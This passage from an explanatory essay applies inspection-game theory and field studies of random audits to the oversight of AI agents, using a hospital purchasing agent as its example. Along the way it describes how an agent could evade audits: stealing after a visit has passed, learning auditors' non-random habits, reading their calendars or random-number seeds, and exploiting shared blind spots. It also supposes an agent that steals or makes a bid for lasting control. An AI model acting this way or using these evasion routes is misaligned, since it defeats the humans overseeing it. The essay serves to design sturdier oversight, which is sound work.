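Rotation makes an AI's knowledge of its colleagues outdated, but the AI can then study their replacements. The hospital could also leave part of its oversight to chance. In a random audit, an auditor uses a chance device, such as a die, to choose what to inspect or when. The purchasing agent could know exactly how the device works and still be unable to predict whether this week's orders will be inspected.

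### The ticket inspector's problem

Mathematicians have studied this kind of oversight since the early 1960s, when the American government commissioned research on arms inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector who can't check everything faces someone who gains by breaking a rule when no one checks. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich.

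If inspectors never check, passengers have no selfish reason to pay. If inspectors check everybody, everybody pays, the checks bring in no fines, and the company is tempted to cut them. Dodging then pays again. Neither policy is stable, so the best one is a mixture in which inspectors check each passenger with some probability p. An honest passenger pays the fare. A dodger pays the fine with probability p and otherwise nothing. The two cost the same on average when:

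p = fare / fine

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty, so that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it. Passengers then gain nothing from knowing the rate, and the company can publish it. The company has to keep each day's random choice of trains secret, because passengers who knew which trains the inspectors would board could dodge the fare on the others.

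Publishing the inspection rate can even help. If passengers believe that the company will stick to its announced rate, it can set the rate slightly above the fare divided by the fine, which makes paying the fare the cheaper choice for every passenger. *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, calls this "leadership".

Munich's real figures roughly matched the formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular dodgers often recognised the inspectors before checks began. An AI agent that could read an auditor's calendar or travel bookings would have a similar advantage.

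### Visits that run out

An inspector with a fixed number of visits has another problem, because the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best schedule for this case. One example is the theft of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft is the one that gives the thief enough for a bomb.

Suppose an auditor can visit the hospital once a year, and a visit exposes only a theft committed that month. Let n be the number of months left, and let the penalty for a theft be b times what the thief would gain. As long as the auditor hasn't yet used the visit and more than one month remains, the best chance of visiting this month is:

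1 / (n + b)

If the penalty equals the gain, an auditor who still has the visit uses it with probability 1/13 in January, 1/12 in February and 1/3 in November, and always uses it in December. A thief can wait for the visit and steal afterwards, which fails only if the visit comes in December. That happens 2 times in 13, so waiting works 11 times in 13.

A heavier penalty changes the best schedule. In the earlier example of a small theft, the purchasing agent stood to lose 20 times what it would gain (b = 20). The best schedule then leaves the visit until December about two-thirds of the time, because the prospect of a visit deters the agent until the visit happens. Waiting for the visit to pass before stealing therefore works only about a third of the time.

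Under von Stengel's assumptions, the best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so the auditor can follow it without knowing what earlier oversight missed.

The auditor could also decide at random each month whether to visit, with a 1-in-12 chance each time. The agent would get no safe period after a visit, unlike the nursing homes that relaxed once their inspectors had left. However, about 35 percent of years would pass without a visit, and the auditor would need the resources for several visits in others.

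### Many small acts or one large one

Let q be the chance that an audit covers a given act, and d the chance that the audit then finds the fault. (In earlier sections d stood for the whole chance of detection, which here is q × d.) If the audits are independent, the chance that they catch at least one of k acts is:

1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ

Suppose the hospital audits a random 1 percent of orders, and each audit has a 50 percent chance of detecting a theft in the order. An agent that steals once has a 0.5 percent chance of being caught, which rises to 39 percent if it steals 100 times. Random audits are therefore useful against small misconduct that an AI repeats, but do little against a single decisive act.

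Even with repeated thefts, the audits in this example are better at catching the agent than at deterring it. Each theft adds only half a percentage point to the risk of being caught, and the small theft in the earlier example was worth attempting at any risk below 4.8 percent. An agent that weighed each theft separately would keep stealing until an audit caught it. Because the audits miss half of what they cover, the hospital would have to audit nearly 10 percent of orders to deter each theft. Even auditing every order would raise the risk to only 50 percent, which would not deter the bid for lasting control, since that was worth making at any risk below 90 percent.

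An organisation can use its auditors better by making some items more likely to be checked than others. Avenhaus reports that in models of arms control, inspectors should put the most effort where cheating would gain the most, though cheats will also concentrate there. The hospital could check every unusually large payment before it goes out, and a random selection of the others.

Random sampling is much less practical for the companies that develop AI. As described earlier, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for serious incidents and found four. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random 1 percent sample would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. Reading that sample at a minute per transcript would take one person, working full time, about 40 years.

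Random human review could still help check AI monitors. Suppose people carefully read 300 transcripts chosen at random from those that a monitor had cleared, and found nothing wrong. If more than 1 percent of the cleared transcripts contained a fault that readers would recognise, the chance of finding none would be less than 5 percent. The developer would learn something about the monitor's common mistakes, but almost nothing about a fault that occurs once in a million transcripts.

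### What happened when governments tried it

Most field studies of audits measure whether people behave better when an audit is more likely, or after they have been through one. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of an audit. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before building began that government auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

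To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour had cost. Olken compared these estimates with what each village said it had spent. He also had four short test roads built to measure how much sand and gravel disappears without any theft.

About 24 percent of spending was missing on average. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, but almost 20 percent still went missing in the villages that expected auditors. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, not proof of theft. Project officials in those villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, so they may have replaced one kind of corruption with another. In a separate test, Olken sent hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. More people attended, but the average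 effect on the missing money was small.

Olken's audits were certain and announced, so his experiment shows the effect of more auditing but not of surprise. Brazil's audits were harder to predict. Starting in 2003, the federal government chose municipalities in public draws held alongside the national lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine a random selection of projects. By February 2015, it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

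In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) found about 8 percent less corruption in municipalities that had already been audited than in those facing their first audit. The lottery had decided which municipalities were in which group, so the earlier audits probably caused the difference.

It is less clear that an AI would react the same way. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors didn't know how likely future audits were, and revised their guesses after their own audits and those of neighbouring municipalities. An AI that had estimated the odds correctly from the start would have no reason to become more careful after an audit.

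The same paper describes a more direct test of uncertain audits, by Zamboni and Litschig. In May 2009, the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. The announcement raised their risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

Random checks can also keep auditors honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a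 fixed fee from a central fund. Everyone knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of being repeated by an independent team, which came unannounced. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked for factories in both halves of the experiment, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much the random second measurements contributed.

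*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. Random selection mainly gave the researchers a fair comparison. The result shows that inspections work on employers, who are not usually trying to outwit the inspector.

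None of these studies compared random audits with equally frequent audits on a predictable schedule. The nursing-home research described earlier comes closer, with its estimate that unpredictable timing was as effective as 10 percent more inspections.

Some organisations already make their security deliberately unpredictable. In 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, developed at the University of Southern California, to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. The program is designed for attackers who watch the patrols before choosing a target. It gives more valuable targets a higher chance of protection, then uses those odds to draw a random schedule. Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody can tell from the record whether the program has prevented one.

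Financial auditors have a rule with a similar purpose. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires them to include an element of unpredictability in what they test, when they test it and how much, because people who know the usual procedures may find it easier to conceal fraud. An auditor might test an account that is normally too small to matter, or visit a warehouse without notice. American standards contain a similar requirement. But auditors can meet these rules by using their own judgement, without choosing anything at random.

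### People make poor dice

An auditor who picks "at random" without a randomizing device will follow habits. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) reports broad agreement among researchers that people's choices show systematic patterns that make them predictable. One of the best known is the alternation bias, described in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*. People asked to imitate coin tosses switch between heads and tails more often than a real coin would.

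In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) asked 20 students to say 300 digits from 1 to 9 in random order, one per second, and then to do it again after a short rest. A program looked for patterns in one of each student's sequences and used them to predict the other. It was right 27 percent of the time on average and 46 percent of the time for the most predictable student, compared with 11 percent for random guessing.

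These habits also differ from person to person. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021), a program compared number sequences from 115 people. About 96 percent of the time, it would rate two sequences by the same person as more alike than two by different people. It did about as well with sequences recorded a week apart, though only 20 people took part in that test.

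Auditors don't choose wards once a second, so an AI would have far fewer choices to learn from. People also show fewer biases when they play competitive games that reward randomness, according to *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a report on physics experiments that used choices made by volunteers. But an AI only needs to predict one ward that the auditor won't visit. If the auditor never visits the same ward two weeks running, the AI could expect no visit this week to the ward visited last week. If the auditor rolled a fair nine-sided die instead, that ward would still have a 1-in-9 chance of a visit.

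### Could an auditor outthink the AI?

An auditor might instead try to work out what the AI expects and do something else. In the 1960s philosophers disagreed about whether this could make a person impossible to predict. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person who is determined to prove a predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows and can do the same calculations. The person works out the prediction and does something different. If the predictor allows for this, the person can work that out too. Scriven concluded that no amount of information about such a person could support a correct prediction.

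Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument depends on a hidden premise, that both sides can finish their calculations. But the amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that lets both finish. If the predictor finishes and the person being predicted doesn't, the prediction can be correct. If the predictor can't finish, it failed only for lack of computing power, which doesn't make the person unpredictable in principle. Scriven could give the person unlimited computing power, but Lewis and Richardson show that, without the hidden premise, that person might have to calculate forever.

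Their objection matters for oversight because a human auditor trying to outthink a much more capable AI would probably be the one who fails to finish reasoning.

Both papers accept that a person can become as unpredictable as a chance device by following its result. With n equally likely options, the predictor will be right only one time in n, however capable it is. Scriven also calculated that successfully outthinking the predictor has less advantage over choosing at random as n grows. If an auditor chooses between two wards by flipping a coin, the AI will guess correctly half the time, but with twelve wards and a twelve-sided die it will do so only about 8 percent of the time, so the auditor could gain little more by outthinking it.

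The device that makes the random draws has to be out of the AI's reach. Many computer programs produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, and an agent that could read the starting number could calculate every later draw. Dice avoid this problem, but the result can still leak if the auditor enters next month's visits in a calendar that the agent can read. Drawing as late as possible is safer. If the auditor is choosing among past orders whose records the agent can no longer change, the draw can take place after the agent has acted, so there is no result for it to discover beforehand.

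People must also accept the result. An auditor who rolls again whenever the die lands on a distant clinic or a busy Friday brings back the habits the die was supposed to remove.

### What a random visit still misses

Choosing audits at random keeps an agent from predicting when and where an auditor will look, but it doesn't hide what the auditor will overlook. In the formula for repeated acts, random selection keeps the agent from lowering q, the chance of an audit, by predicting audits. It doesn't affect d, the chance that an audit catches the theft, which depends on the auditor's skill and methods. If the agent keeps to a blind spot that all the auditors share, as in the previous section, d is zero, and so is the agent's risk, even if it steals a thousand times and the hospital audits every order. Olken's villages had a milder version of this problem, since so much money went missing even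 where an audit was certain.

The hospital could also randomly vary what auditors do, as the auditing standards suggest. Suppose there are four possible checks, such as counting boxes or phoning the supplier, and each detectable theft would show up in only one of them. If the auditor always counts boxes, the agent can avoid thefts that leave the count wrong. If the auditor picks one of the four checks at random, each detectable theft has a 25 percent chance of being exposed in an audit. A theft that none of the four checks would reveal would still go undetected.

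Random audits may also make auditors less alert. Most of the orders a die selects will be honest, and the studies of rare targets described earlier found that people want more evidence before reporting something they seldom see. Airports deal with this partly by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures, which shows managers how many the screeners miss. A hospital could similarly slip false invoices into its auditors' samples and measure d directly, but only for the kinds of fraud that someone had thought to imitate.
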